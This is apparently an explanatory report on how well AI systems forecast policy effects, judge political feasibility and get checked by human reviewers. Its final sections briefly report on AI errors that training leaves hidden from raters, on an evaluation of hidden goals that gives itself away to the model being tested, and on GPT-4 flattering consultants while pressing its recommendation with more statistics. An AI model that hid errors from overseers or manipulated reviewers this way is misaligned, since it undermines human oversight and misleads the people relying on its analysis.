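$$d = \frac{\bar{y}_T - \bar{y}_C}{s}$$

Suppose companies in a trial take 20 days on average to report an incident, with a standard deviation of 10 days, but those that get a reminder letter take 18. The effect is $(18-20)/10 = -0.2$ standard deviations. A model that predicted 17.5 days would be off by 0.05 standard deviations, which is close to Astra's median error.

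| Error, in standard deviations | GPT-6 Astra | Mean of the other papers | Always predict zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median absolute error | 0.053 | 0.082 | Not reported |
| Mean absolute error | 0.098 | 0.122 | Not reported |
| Mean squared error | 0.021 | 0.035 | 0.040 |
| Mean squared error, minus sampling noise | 0.015 | 0.032 | 0.038 |

The last row covers only 19 papers. It allows for imprecision in the trials' results, which would make even a perfect forecast of the true effect differ slightly from the reported figure.

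Astra clearly beat both simple benchmarks, but its errors are small partly because the effects are small. Always predicting zero gives a mean squared error of 0.040, so the typical (root-mean-square) effect is $\sqrt{0.040} = 0.20$ standard deviations. Astra's typical error by the same measure is $\sqrt{0.021} \approx 0.15$. In the reminder-letter trial, that would be an error of a day and a half on an effect of two days. Removing the sampling noise lowers the ratio of typical error to typical effect from about 73% to about 61%. Forecasts this accurate are useful information about a trial, but they are less precise than the figure of 0.053 makes them sound.

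A careful analyst would do more than predict zero, for example by averaging the results of earlier trials of the same intervention. Vivalt tried this on an older collection of studies and got a mean squared error of 0.095. Those studies had larger effects, though, and the error fell to 0.035 when she rescaled the effects to the size of those in the new studies. Astra's error was lower, at 0.021, but with so few papers the difference could be due to chance.

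The models' estimates of their own uncertainty were also fairly accurate. Vivalt asked for a range that would contain the result 80% of the time. The ranges from five of the six models contained it between 75% and 83% of the time, but those from the oldest, GPT-5.1, did so only 65% of the time. Results were also harder to predict where the models gave wider ranges. The ranges may be more valuable to a policy analyst than the point forecasts, because they show which forecasts deserve more scrutiny.

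Most of the questions that Vivalt started with never reached the final sample.

| Stage | Questions left | Papers left |
|---|---|---|
| Questions that AI wrote from the plans | 14,103 | 39 |
| Paper reports a result that matches | 5,307 | 39 |
| Result converts to standard deviations | 3,171 | 39 |
| Result is a treatment effect | 3,068 | 39 |
| Match is close enough, and the effect is of a simple type | 1,459 | 36 |

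About 10% of the questions remained. The reviewers who judged the matches did not see the forecasts, so they couldn't have favoured questions that the models got right. But the results don't show how accurate the models were on the other 90%, including questions about outcomes that the researchers planned to measure but never reported.

The 862 questions are less evidence than they seem, because three papers supplied 71% of them. When Vivalt excluded those papers, whose plans contained findings from a pilot, 251 questions remained and Astra still outperformed the benchmarks. Vivalt's main error figures weight each paper equally, which keeps a few papers from dominating the average, but the sample is better thought of as 21 cases.

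The models may have already seen the results they were asked to predict, so Vivalt searched for earlier disclosures in companion papers, seminar abstracts, authors' CVs and news reports, and removed a whole paper if any of its results might have been public. She also asked the models to say when they recalled a result. They reported recalling none from the 39 papers but some from papers she had excluded, which suggests that asking can detect recall. She then removed the papers that each model had predicted best, up to about half the sample, and the models still beat the average of the remaining papers. Prior exposure to the results could still explain part of the models' accuracy, but probably not most of it.

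A bigger limitation for policy is that 37 of the 39 papers used some form of randomised design, so Vivalt's result is strong evidence that AI can forecast trial results but very little evidence about whether it can forecast the effects of laws. The other two papers studied actual policies: school phone bans and limits on buying sugary drinks with American food benefits. Both are in a group of three papers that together supplied only 53 of the 1,459 questions. No paper in the sample studied a legal duty on AI developers.

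### Changes to a platform's rules

*No Note Is an Island* (Fan, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports a test with real policies from Weibo, a Chinese social media platform where users can attach corrections to other people's posts. The test used five changes that Weibo made to this system between November 2023 and October 2025. Under one change, Weibo paid users 5 to 50 yuan for approved corrections.

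Four AI models and 12 people familiar with the system read each policy and up to 90 days of earlier data. They predicted whether four measures, such as the number of corrections submitted, would rise, fall or stay within 20% of the level a statistical model projected without the change. With two time windows, this made 40 questions in total. The questions are similar in format to the memo's forecast that incidents will fall by a fifth.

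| Share of correct answers | Days 1–14 | Days 29–90 | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 70.0% | 63.3% | 66.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 53.3% | 53.3% | 53.3% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 56.7% | 46.7% | 51.7% |
| Human forecasters | 51.2% | 48.7% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3.6 | 53.3% | 25.0% | 39.2% |

Someone who always answered "rise" would have scored 40%. Compared with that, Astra did well, but the humans did only slightly better, even though they knew the system.

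But Astra's lead over the average human is fewer than seven of the 40 questions, and the questions are not independent. After Weibo began paying users, six of the eight correct answers were "rise", so a single correct guess that payment would raise the measures could account for most of a lead that size. The answers also don't always reflect a policy's effect. Five of the eight measures fell after Weibo updated the help page describing its rules, but the update is unlikely to have caused this. Fan and colleagues make no causal claim.

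Leakage is a more serious problem here than in Vivalt's study. All five changes happened before Astra's knowledge cut-off, and Fan and colleagues report no check on whether the model had learned what followed. Astra may not have memorised the obscure daily counts of Weibo corrections, but its training data could have included later discussion of whether the payments worked. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a synthesis of Metaculus's analyses, cites this risk as a reason to doubt claims of AI parity that rest on already resolved questions.

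The researchers also had the models guide a simulation of Weibo's daily activity. The simulation's forecasts barely correlated with actual activity (between -0.10 and 0.16), which may be partly due to the simulation itself. Legislators have little need for daily figures, but they do need to know the size of an effect, and a correct forecast of "rise" doesn't distinguish a 25% increase from a 300% increase.

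### From a trial to a national law

A national AI law differs from a trial in several ways, and some of them matter more for transfer than others.

| Randomised trial | National AI law |
|---|---|
| Many participants, so individual luck mostly averages out | One country and one outcome |
| Participants usually can't change the treatment | Companies look for loopholes, lobby, sue or move |
| The setting usually stays much the same | The regulated technology changes during the forecast period |
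| A control group shows what would have happened otherwise | No control group |
| Researchers fix the treatment in advance | The legislature may amend the law midway |

The missing control group makes a forecast hard to score, but not necessarily less accurate. The other differences can reduce its accuracy.

With 1,000 people in each group of a trial, chance typically moves the measured effect by about $\sqrt{2/1000} \approx 0.045$ standard deviations. A law's effect in one state isn't averaged over many cases in this way, so even a correct forecast of how the reporting duty would work on average across 100 similar states could be far off for the one state that adopts it. The AI system should therefore give a much wider range for a law than for a trial, and good calibration on trials doesn't show that it will widen the range by the right amount.

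Strategic responses are probably the hardest part to predict. Whether a company uses the open-investigation loophole in the memo's duty depends on its lawyers, its competitors and the chance of a penalty. Participants in a trial of reminder letters rarely respond so strategically. The policy forecast also has to cover AI systems that will be on sale in 2029, which no one can describe yet.

Legislators may also amend the bill in response to the forecast. If they read that the duty will achieve little and tighten it, a forecast that was right about the original bill will look wrong. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) lists this kind of feedback among the field's unsolved problems.

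Policy forecasts are also conditional, and about a year ago the Forecasting Research Institute found that the AI models of the time did significantly worse on conditional questions, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*. The experts the blog's writer consulted thought AI had since improved but was still worse than top superforecasters, and they wouldn't guess whether it beat an average smart person. They expect a better measurement within a few months.

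A correct conditional forecast can still mislead a legislator. Suppose the state will adopt the duty only after a wave of accidents. A good forecaster will predict more incidents with the duty than without it, even if the duty prevents some, because its adoption is a sign of a dangerous period. The legislator wants to know how the duty itself affects the number of incidents, so the aide has to ask for that explicitly.

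Forecasting a policy's effect and knowing how to design a study that measures it seem to be partly separate skills. In *InterveneBench*, Shi, Shi and colleagues (2026) asked models to design studies of real policies and compared the designs with 744 published ones. The best model, GPT-5.1, chose the right statistical approach only 49.3% of the time, although it beat both of Vivalt's simple benchmarks at forecasting. GPT-5.1 is now old, and newer models may design better studies, but its results are a reason not to infer one ability from the other.

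### What would support transfer?

The most direct evidence would come from repeating Vivalt's study with laws. Economists regularly estimate the effects of new laws with difference-in-differences designs, and many publish their plans first. With a few dozen such studies, researchers could compare a model's errors on laws with its errors on trials. If the errors were similar relative to the size of the effects, the case that accuracy carries over would be much stronger. The laws needn't concern AI, but those that regulate a few large companies would be the most informative.

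Researchers could also use old models to test longer-range forecasts without waiting years for the outcomes. GPT-5.1's knowledge ends in September 2024, so they can ask it today what a law adopted that autumn would achieve within two years, and then check its forecast against what happened. This works only if the model has no access to later information. Vivalt found GPT-5.1 less accurate than its successors, so the test would probably understate current systems' accuracy.

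The institute could also test whether the systems with the best short-term scores do best on policy. ForecastBench had tested 527 forecasters by August. The institute could ask the AI systems among them for three-year policy forecasts now, store the answers, and compare the two rankings in 2029. By then most of those systems will be obsolete, and the aide will be using one with no long-term record. But if the ranking held for the old systems, she would have good reason to rely on a new system's short-term scores.

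### Does AI only have to beat people?

Vivalt's reply to many of these doubts is that decision-makers often have no trial to consult, so AI forecasts only need to improve on the human forecasts they would replace. This is the right standard for choosing between forecasters, and it requires less of AI's accuracy to carry over. Having a single case, a changing technology and a law that may be amended makes forecasting harder for people too. AI forecasts can be much less accurate for laws than for trials and still be more accurate than human forecasts, as long as people's accuracy falls by about as much.

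Human policy forecasts also aren't very accurate, as the record of official cost estimates shows. According to Astral Codex Ten, a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks, so the aide's realistic alternative to an AI forecast is her own guess or a figure from someone with a stake in the bill.

The evidence that AI would forecast policy better than people is weaker than the reply suggests. Vivalt compared the models with statistical benchmarks, not with people answering the same questions. The Weibo test included only 12 people and five policies, and had no protection against leakage. People may also lose less accuracy than AI on some policy questions. For example, a former regulator may know how the affected companies behaved under earlier rules, and much of that knowledge was never written down.

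An AI forecast from a top system is probably better than an aide's unaided guess, and the legislator should use it if those are her options. But that doesn't make it reliable enough to decide a vote. She can ask the system for an 80% range, widen it because the system's calibration comes from easier questions, and check whether the recommendation holds across the range. Suppose the widened range runs from a 35% fall in incidents to a 10% rise. If she would adopt the duty for the earlier warnings alone, the forecast hardly matters. If she would adopt it only for a fall of at least 15%, the range is too wide to settle the decision.

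## Can a judgment of political feasibility be shown right or wrong?

The memo's fifth line is "The bill has a realistic path through both chambers this session." The session ends within months, and everyone will then know whether the bill passed, so this claim looks easier to check than the forecast of serious incidents. Passage would mean the AI system was almost certainly right that a path existed, but the system may still have been right if the bill fails, because the sponsor may never have tried to get it passed.

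### "Will pass" and "could pass"

A policy is politically feasible if a government could adopt it and keep it in force, given who would support or oppose it and how hard its backers try. Majone (1975), in *On the notion of political feasibility*, complained that people often confuse feasibility with political cost and political opportunity. A reporting duty might cost the governor some donations from technology companies, and an election year might be a bad time to propose it, but neither fact means it can't pass.

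Feasibility also differs from probability. Southwood points out in *The feasibility issue* that Australia almost certainly won't invade Tuvalu, yet it easily could. Many philosophers therefore ask how likely success would be if someone tried. Gilabert and Lawford-Smith turned this idea into two tests in *Political Feasibility* (2012), which Hamlin quotes in full in *Feasibility Four Ways* (2017). Under the yes-or-no test, an outcome is feasible for someone only if her action doesn't conflict with a hard constraint, such as a law of nature. Under the comparative test, one outcome is more feasible than another if it is more likely to happen when the person responsible tries to bring it about. That likelihood depends on soft constraints, such as unfriendly institutions or public attitudes.

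Almost any bill passes the yes-or-no test, so a legislator learns much more from the comparative one. Lawford-Smith (2012), in *Understanding Political Feasibility*, writes the degree of feasibility as

$$SF(O) = P(O \mid \max A)$$

where $O$ is the outcome and $\max A$ is the action that gives it the best chance. For the incident bill, the best action might be an all-out campaign in which the sponsor gives up her other bills, trades votes and spends weeks with the committee. Say the bill would then have a 60% chance, and no chance otherwise. If there is only a 20% chance that she will run such a campaign, the probability that the bill passes is

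$$0.2 \times 0.6 = 0.12$$

"It will probably fail" and "it could well pass" are then both true. If a memo gives only one figure, without the question it answers, that figure could be 12% or 60%.

The answer also depends on who is trying. In Lawford-Smith's account, other people's reluctance makes an outcome less feasible for you, but your own reluctance doesn't. For example, Kim Jong-un could easily let North Koreans emigrate, but Australia can't easily take them in, because he won't let them leave. Similarly, a committee chair can easily give the incident bill a hearing, while a first-term legislator may have no way to get one. The memo doesn't specify whose path it describes.

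The focus on trying has its critics. Southwood imagines a version of the swimmer Michael Phelps who is so afraid of jellyfish that he can't bring himself to try to save someone drowning among harmless ones. He would succeed if he tried, so the account implies that the rescue is feasible for him, which seems wrong to many people. A party leader whose members would remove her for backing a bill may be in a similar position. Southwood also doubts that the account works for groups that don't act as one, which may include a legislature with two hostile parties. An analyst can avoid much of this difficulty by naming a person and an action, such as the sponsor and her campaign.

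### What passage and failure reveal

If a bill passes, anyone who said that it couldn't pass was wrong. If it fails, someone who said that it could pass may still be right. To see how uneven the evidence is, imagine that the aide considers two possibilities equally likely. Either the bill is feasible, with a 60% chance after an all-out campaign, or it is nearly hopeless, with a 5% chance. As before, there is a 20% chance of a campaign and no chance of passage without one. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives these results:

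| What the aide learns | Her probability that the bill was feasible |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% |
| It passed | 92% |
| It failed, and she doesn't know how hard the sponsor tried | 47% |
| It failed after an all-out campaign | 30% |
| It failed without a campaign | 50% |

Failure alone barely changes her mind. She learns much more if she also knows how hard the sponsor tried, so anyone who wants to check feasibility judgments later should keep a record of the effort. (The last row assumes that the sponsor is as likely to campaign for a hopeless bill as for a feasible one. Sponsors probably prefer bills they expect to pass, so the lack of a campaign is usually slight evidence against feasibility.)

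Passage isn't perfect evidence of feasibility either. Southwood and Wiens (2016), in *"Actual" Does Not Imply "Feasible"*, argue that something can happen by fluke without having been feasible. If a bill passes by one vote while two opponents are stuck in a snowstorm, its sponsor had no path she could have relied on. Lawford-Smith's yes-or-no version would still count the bill as feasible, since it requires only a probability above zero.

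Publishing a judgment can also change the outcome. If the sponsor reads that her bill could realistically pass, and this raises the chance of a campaign from 20% to 50%, the chance of passage rises from 12% to 30%. If she reads instead that the bill is hopeless, she might drop it, and its failure would then seem to confirm the judgment. The 60% chance of passage with a campaign is less sensitive to publication because it already assumes the campaign happens, but publication could lower it by alerting the bill's opponents.

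### A version of the line that can fail

Majone's remedy for vague talk of feasibility is to restate it as specific constraints. He sorts these into limits on political resources, limits on how a policy may distribute costs and benefits, and limits that institutions impose. For the incident bill, an AI system might produce claims like these:

| Type of constraint | Claim | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
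| Political resources | The sponsor will make this one of her three priority bills | Ask the sponsor |
| Costs and benefits | Small developers will stay neutral if the penalties exempt them | Ask their trade association |
| Institutions | The committee chair will hold a hearing by 1 March | Ask the chair, then look at the calendar |

The aide can find out within weeks whether any of these claims is false. If the chair refuses to hold a hearing, the aide knows which obstacle the sponsor has to remove. She could not have learned that from the phrase "a realistic path." The list can still omit an obstacle, such as a governor who plans to veto the bill.

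She should also ask the system for the probability that the bill passes this session and the probability that it passes if the sponsor makes it a priority. She can calculate a Brier score for the first when the session ends, whatever happens. She can score the second only if the sponsor makes the bill a priority, but the sponsor needs that estimate to decide whether to do so.

### The moratorium on state AI laws

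In May 2025, the US House of Representatives passed President Trump's budget bill by 215 votes to 214. The bill included a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws. Senate Republicans rewrote the moratorium as a condition for receiving certain federal broadband money, but on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

Before the vote, lawyers and commentators often warned that the moratorium might not survive the Byrd Rule, which restricts non-budgetary provisions. In June the Senate's parliamentarian, who advises on the rule, cleared a version of the moratorium. Anyone who had said it would fail at that step was wrong about that version. Those who said only that it might fail couldn't have been wrong, so their warning can't count as a success.

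The House vote is weaker evidence of feasibility than it looks, because the moratorium's passage was fairly close to a fluke. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene said afterwards that she hadn't known about the moratorium and would have voted against the bill if she had. The bill passed by one vote, so her opposition would have defeated it unless the leadership had won over someone else or removed the moratorium.

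The Senate's 99 to 1 vote to remove the moratorium, on the other hand, makes it look more hopeless than it was. Two days before the vote, the moratorium's main backer, Ted Cruz, had agreed on a five-year version with Marsha Blackburn, a prominent Republican opponent. She withdrew from the deal the next day. Democrats and their allies held 47 seats, so they needed only four Republicans to strike the moratorium. Once its supporters knew they would lose, they gained little by voting for it, and Cruz himself voted to remove it. Because the vote came after the deal had collapsed, its margin is very weak evidence of how close the deal had come to working.

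| Judgment someone could have made in June 2025 | What the Senate vote shows |
|---|---|
| The Senate will keep the moratorium in the budget bill | False |
| The moratorium has a 30% chance of surviving | Counts slightly against the forecaster |
| The moratorium could survive if Cruz offers enough concessions | Open, though the failed deal is evidence against it |
| Congress could pass a moratorium together with strict national safety rules | Open, because the vote was on a different proposal |
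| No federal moratorium is feasible | Open, with some support |

Backers of the moratorium tried again in December 2025, through the yearly defence bill, and failed. Two serious failed attempts are stronger evidence against feasibility than one, but the second adds less than an independent test would because many of the same people opposed both. Trump then issued his order against state AI laws. The order doesn't show that a moratorium was feasible, because it left those laws in force, though his supporters could describe it as another route to the same goal.

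### The Illinois audit law

In July 2026, Illinois enacted an AI law that requires audits from 2028. Two earlier California bills had given some reason to doubt that a state could do this. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers to hire outside auditors every year. Its successor, SB 53, became law in 2025, after its sponsor had removed an audit requirement. If an analyst had concluded from these precedents that no American state could enact compulsory audits, the Illinois law alone would have proved that conclusion wrong.

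The Illinois bill's passage doesn't refute an analyst who gave it a 20% chance, since one in five bills given those odds should pass. It also doesn't show that audits are feasible everywhere. Democrats control both chambers and the governorship in Illinois, so a state with divided government would be a separate test, as would Congress.

Enactment shows that Illinois could adopt audits, but not that it can keep the law in force. Lawford-Smith treats an outcome as feasible or infeasible for a given length of time, and an audit requirement achieves little if the state repeals it before any audits take place. Colorado's first AI law did not last until its start date. Opponents of the Illinois law have at least 17 months before the audits begin, so whether Illinois can sustain them will remain open until 2028 at the earliest.

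### Checks that don't wait for a vote

The legislator has to decide whether to back the incident bill long before the session ends, so the aide has to rely on proxy checks.

She could get a probability of passage from a forecaster with a good record. AI systems' records on news questions are more relevant here than they were for the law's effects, because tests use questions like "Will this bill pass by June?" But a forecaster can score well without knowing anything about any bill. Congress enacts about 2% of the bills its members introduce, so someone who answers 2% every time will get an excellent Brier score of about 0.02. The probability is also an estimate of what will happen, and a sponsor who drops her bill after reading "2%" has mistaken it for an estimate of what she could achieve.

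A panel of lobbyists and former legislative staff can address feasibility directly. The idea is old, and *The prediction of political feasibility* proposed a systematic method in 1969. Panelists often know what members have said in private, which no database records, but they may also have clients who want the bill to fail. The aide can ask each panelist separately which members would have to change their votes and compare the names, because two experts can both say "40%" and still disagree about whose votes would have to change.

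Polls are cheaper but give less direct evidence of feasibility, because a popular bill can still fail. Supporters of SB 1047 had polls showing strong public support, but Newsom vetoed the bill. Polls are most useful when decision-makers fear how voters will react on that particular issue.

Historical analogues are good for correcting overconfidence. Southwood and Wiens begin with the standard examples of changes that once seemed infeasible, including the abolition of slavery and votes for women. Such lists omit the proposals that seemed infeasible and were, so they show that confident pessimists are sometimes wrong but not how often. There are also very few precedents for AI laws. Before July 2026, the Californian bills were reasonable analogues for the one in Illinois, but a forecast based on them would have been wrong.

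### Can another panel's forecast serve as the answer?

Reciprocal scoring, which Karger, Monrad and colleagues proposed in 2021, rewards careful answers to questions that no event will settle. Two panels of skilled forecasters answer the same question separately, and each forecaster is scored on how closely she predicts the other panel's median. If she believes the other panel is competent, honest and has the same information as she does, her best prediction of its median is her own best estimate of the truth. In a test with questions that did resolve, Karger and colleagues found that people under this system were about as accurate as people under ordinary scoring. They also used it to forecast how Covid policies would affect deaths.

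The aide could ask two panels how likely the incident bill is to pass if the sponsor makes it her priority. The table shows how three members of panel A score when panel B's median is 40%. Lower is better, as with the Brier score. The last column shows what they would have scored if the sponsor had made the bill her priority and it had passed.

| Answer | Reciprocal score | Brier score if the bill passes |
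|---|---|---|
| 40% | $(0.4-0.4)^2 = 0$ | $(0.4-1)^2 = 0.36$ |
| 60% | $(0.6-0.4)^2 = 0.04$ | $(0.6-1)^2 = 0.16$ |
| 90% | $(0.9-0.4)^2 = 0.25$ | $(0.9-1)^2 = 0.01$ |

The forecaster who answered 90% may have heard the committee chair privately promise his support. Reciprocal scoring gives her the worst score of the three, so she would have scored better by withholding the information and answering 40%. This is a serious weakness for political questions, where private information is often the most valuable. The method works better when both panels have the same evidence and the hard part is interpreting it.

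The panels can agree and still be wrong. If both rely on the same newspaper's incorrect count of likely votes, they will agree on a wrong answer and everyone will score well. They could even score well by all answering 50%.

This problem is worse with AI panels, because two copies of one model are barely independent, and models from different companies learn from much of the same text. For *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, Vasilyev (2026) asked five chatbot configurations from three companies to rate the long-term effects of 40 presidential actions over 30 days. When two different configurations rated the same action on the same day, one rating was positive and the other negative in only about 4% of cases. The questions are hard and contested, so this agreement could reflect shared knowledge or shared bias. Vasilyev measured robustness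 because there are no correct answers to compare the ratings with.

He also had the chatbots rate 15 ambitious reforms, but told them to ignore political difficulty and assume the support of all branches of government. He concedes that some of the reforms target the conditions that stop governments from adopting them. A high rating for such a reform is therefore not evidence that anyone could pass it. An aide who asks a chatbot for "the best reforms" may get proposals based on the same assumption without being told so.

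### How well does AI judge politics?

The available studies mostly test skills close to judging feasibility, such as predicting votes. *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (Lucau and Voicu, 2026) cites a simulation of voting in the European Parliament that scored 0.793 on F1, an accuracy measure with a maximum of 1. That is useful, but members of a parliament often vote with their party, and a bill reaches a floor vote only after it has passed the earlier stages, where most bills fail.

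Lucau and Voicu's own study is closer to the memo's problem. They gave six models 15 Romanian legislative proposals and asked for the reasons behind each one, then had another model compare the answers with the official explanations. The three best models averaged more than 4.6 out of 5 for overall similarity. They did well on standard bills, such as those putting EU directives into national law, but for politically unusual proposals they produced plausible reasons with no basis in the official record. The sample is small and a model scored the answers, but the pattern is a bad sign for feasibility judgments, since whether a bill can pass often depends on unusual local facts, such as a feud between two committee members.

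### Replacing the experts

If a model could stand in for a panel of political experts, the aide could check feasibility in minutes. Wu (2025), in *Large Language Models Can Be a Viable Substitute for Expert Political Surveys*, found that models can reproduce at least one kind of expert judgment. For each of the 7,503 possible pairs of 123 American federal agencies, he asked three models which agency people perceive as more liberal, then turned the answers into a score for each agency. The scores correlated at 0.80 to 0.90 with those from a 2014 survey of more than 1,500 federal executives.

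This is strong agreement, but the models may have read the survey's results or articles based on them. A huge amount has also been written about the reputations of federal agencies, which usually isn't true of a state committee's voting intentions. Wu recommends substituting models for experts only when there is a good theoretical reason to measure something and researchers could once have surveyed the experts but no longer can. The aide can still phone a lobbyist, so her case doesn't meet the second condition.

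Wu's approach may be more useful for looking back. After the 99-to-1 vote, experts could hardly report what they had thought of the moratorium's chances without being influenced by the result. The result can't influence the answers of a model whose training ended in early 2025, so researchers could ask such a model about the moratorium and compare its answers with what people wrote at the time. This would help show whether the defeat was as predictable as it now seems.

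### Predicting what the public wants

Analysts can also use models to stand in for voters. Fuentes-Jofre and Candia (2026) tested this in *Language models compress human preference geometry while political structure remains prompt-sensitive*, using data from 1,991 Chilean adults who each made 20 choices between policy proposals. They gave models a description of each person and asked which proposal that person would choose. On the choices held back for testing, the models were right 53.0% to 61.4% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A simple rule that always picks the proposal more popular among real participants was right 67.9% of the time.

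The best model therefore achieved about two-thirds of that rule's improvement over guessing (11.4 percentage points out of 17.9). That has some value, but the rule needs no information about the individual. It does need data from real people, which someone who replaces a poll with a chatbot hopes to avoid collecting. The models were also sensitive to irrelevant details. Swapping the order of the two proposals changed between 17% and 31% of the choices in Chile.

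The simulated people were also much too alike. Their positions varied only 0.4% to 6.2% as much as the real participants' in the main comparisons for Chile. A bill with majority support can still fail because a minority strongly opposes it, and a simulation that understates differences between people could easily miss that minority. Fuentes-Jofre and Candia tested open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, so the strongest commercial systems might do better. Even a perfect prediction of public preferences would not show whether a legislature would act on them.

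### Proposals that experts like but consider hard to carry out

An AI system can also propose a policy without accounting for who would resist it. In *Can Large Language Models Become Policy Refinement Partners?*, Ke, Zhou and Zhao (2025) removed the recommendations from ten papers on Chinese social security and had two models write new ones. Three experts ranked the original and new recommendations without knowing which were which. Those from DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, came first for nine of the ten papers, while those from OpenAI's GPT-4o came last for nine.

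The experts ranked DeepSeek-R1's proposals first, but their comments were less favourable. Ke and colleagues sorted the comments into categories and found that the model's proposals typically faced greater barriers to implementation, cost more and carried higher risks than those of the human researchers. The experts apparently gave detail and ambition more weight than these drawbacks. A high overall rating for AI policy work is therefore poor evidence that its proposals are feasible.

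The comparison has some flaws. The team had DeepSeek-R1 condense the human recommendations into bullet points to make the formats match. Other people checked the meaning, but the condensed versions may have lost detail that the experts would have rewarded. The comparison also covered only ten papers, and both models are now old. No government tried the proposals, so the comments on implementation are untested judgments of feasibility.

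One of DeepSeek-R1's answers, on social insurance for delivery riders, proposed that platforms pay part of the riders' insurance and face fines of two to three times any contributions they evaded. It also assessed the proposal's feasibility, predicting "less social resistance" because the design considered both companies' costs and workers' interests and because large platforms could absorb some of the expense. The human researchers' recommendations had no such assessment, so DeepSeek-R1's looked more complete. But the reasons it gave describe the proposal's design and are not evidence of what the platforms would do, which someone would have had to find out by asking them.

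## Do human and AI reviewers catch the errors that matter?

The aide can ask a colleague or a second AI system to review the memo on incident reporting before it reaches the legislator. The review is worth doing only if it finds errors that could change the legislator's vote, such as the loophole in section 2(f). Researchers have measured how well people and AI systems find errors, though mostly in hospitals and scientific journals rather than policy offices.

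### Why AI errors may be harder to find

Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why reviewers may find it harder to spot errors in research done by AI than in research done by people. They were writing about alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as people intend, and some of the reasons fit policy analysis better than others.

Training for human approval removes the mistakes that human raters notice and leaves those they miss. Suppose a model makes 80 obvious errors and 20 subtle ones, and raters notice 90% of the obvious errors and 10% of the subtle ones. If training removes everything they notice, 8 obvious and 18 subtle errors remain. A reviewer who notices errors at the same rates would have caught 74 of the original 100, but will catch only about 9 of the remaining 26. Her detection rate falls from 74% to 35%, even though she misses fewer errors (17 instead of 26).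 This applies to policy writing as much as to research.

AI systems also make mistakes that people wouldn't. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an AI researcher that names a test for hidden goals "scheming_test.py", which reveals its purpose to the model taking it. Reviewers were similarly unprepared for the invented references in South Africa's draft policy. But reviewers learn, and checking the bibliography is now an obvious step, so this problem applies mainly to types of mistake that haven't yet caused a scandal.

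Errors in AI outputs are also correlated, because the outputs come from the same models and training data. This is as much a problem for policy as for alignment. If a think tank, an agency and a lobbyist all ask the same model about reporting deadlines, a legislator may receive three memos with the same omission.

Reviewers also miss more errors when the volume of documents forces them to hurry. The House drafting office already has this problem, with about five working hours per document. The problem is less serious at the end of the process, because a legislature passes a limited number of laws and could review each one properly.

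The worry that applies least to policy is that AI systems will rely on arguments people can't follow. Alignment researchers might have to either trust such an argument or go without a solution. But a legislator can vote against a bill that nobody can explain to her, and a federal agency has to give reasons that a court can follow.

Bowkis and colleagues add that most fields correct their errors over time, but an overoptimistic safety assessment could lead a company to release a dangerous AI system before anyone finds the mistake. Errors in policy are usually easier to correct, because a state can replace a bad law, as Colorado did. But a law against rare disasters may never produce enough evidence to show that it is bad.

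Policy texts also have readers with a strong motive to find faults. Companies that would have to obey the incident duty will pay lawyers to attack it, and the plaintiffs in the Minnesota deepfake case exposed the state's fake citations. This is an advantage over alignment research, but opponents can't read a private memo, and they publicise only the faults that help their case. Developers would therefore keep quiet about the open-investigation loophole.

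### How many errors do people catch?

The best evidence comes from medicine, where AI systems draft notes and messages for doctors to approve. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors that researchers had planted.

A software vendor's preprint, cited in *One note in three* (2026), suggests a similar rate. Clinicians working without aids found errors in 6.2% of the AI-written notes, while the vendor's automated reviewer flagged errors in 24.4% of the same set. If every automated flag was correct, the clinicians noticed about a quarter of the faulty notes. Some of the flags were probably false alarms, though, and the vendor had an interest in the result.

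Human reviewers do better in some settings. *For the record*, a review of AI note-taking in healthcare, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Misheard words may be easier to catch because they often turn a sentence into nonsense, while a language model's mistakes tend to read smoothly.

Policy reviewers may be worse than doctors at catching errors. A doctor has usually met the patient and can check the note against her own memory, but an aide reviewing a memo about a study of 60 companies has no such memory.

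Reviewers also put in very different amounts of effort. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, physicians left 14.9% of 960 AI-drafted notes unedited. One physician changed 1.9% of the words on average and another changed 69.3%. An unedited note may have been correct, but the range suggests that a rule requiring human review, like the Transportation Department's, is a poor guide to how much checking will happen.

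There is less evidence on whether expertise helps reviewers catch errors. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* reports that one of 50 AI drafts described a splint and dressing the patient never received. Five of the six physicians who worked from that draft removed the false detail, and the least experienced left it in. One would expect less experienced reviewers to miss more errors, but this is a single case.

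A good draft doesn't necessarily save the reviewer time. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026), three physicians rated 24 AI-drafted reports as nearly equal to their own work, but their reviews took as long as before because they were responsible for the reports and had to verify everything.

Reviewers can save time by trusting the draft, but this is risky. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested the effect with AI agents as the reviewers. When they knew that 30% of drafts contained an error, they looked something up in all 40 reviews and no wrong figure reached the client. When the researchers told them that the rate was 3%, they looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews, and a wrong figure reached the client in 22.5% of briefs. The skipped checks saved 21 minutes per draft. At an assumed cost of 600 minutes per missed error, they also caused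 an average loss of

$$0.225 \times 600 = 135 \text{ minutes}$$

These figures don't show how people would behave, but people have a related weakness. They tend to miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare. Human reviewers may therefore catch a smaller share of errors as AI drafts improve. An office could measure this by planting a few errors in its drafts and counting how many its reviewers find. The result may be too optimistic, since planted errors can be easier to spot than natural ones.

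### What does AI persuasion mean for reviewers?

The aide might also question the AI system about its own memo. Walsh's *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users* describes a study of 72 consultants who did this with GPT-4 while choosing which of a fictitious company's brands to invest in. When they challenged its recommendation, the model produced more statistics in its favour. When they persisted, it apologised and flattered them but kept its conclusion. GPT-4 is now very old, but the researchers' advice to check facts outside the chat still makes sense.

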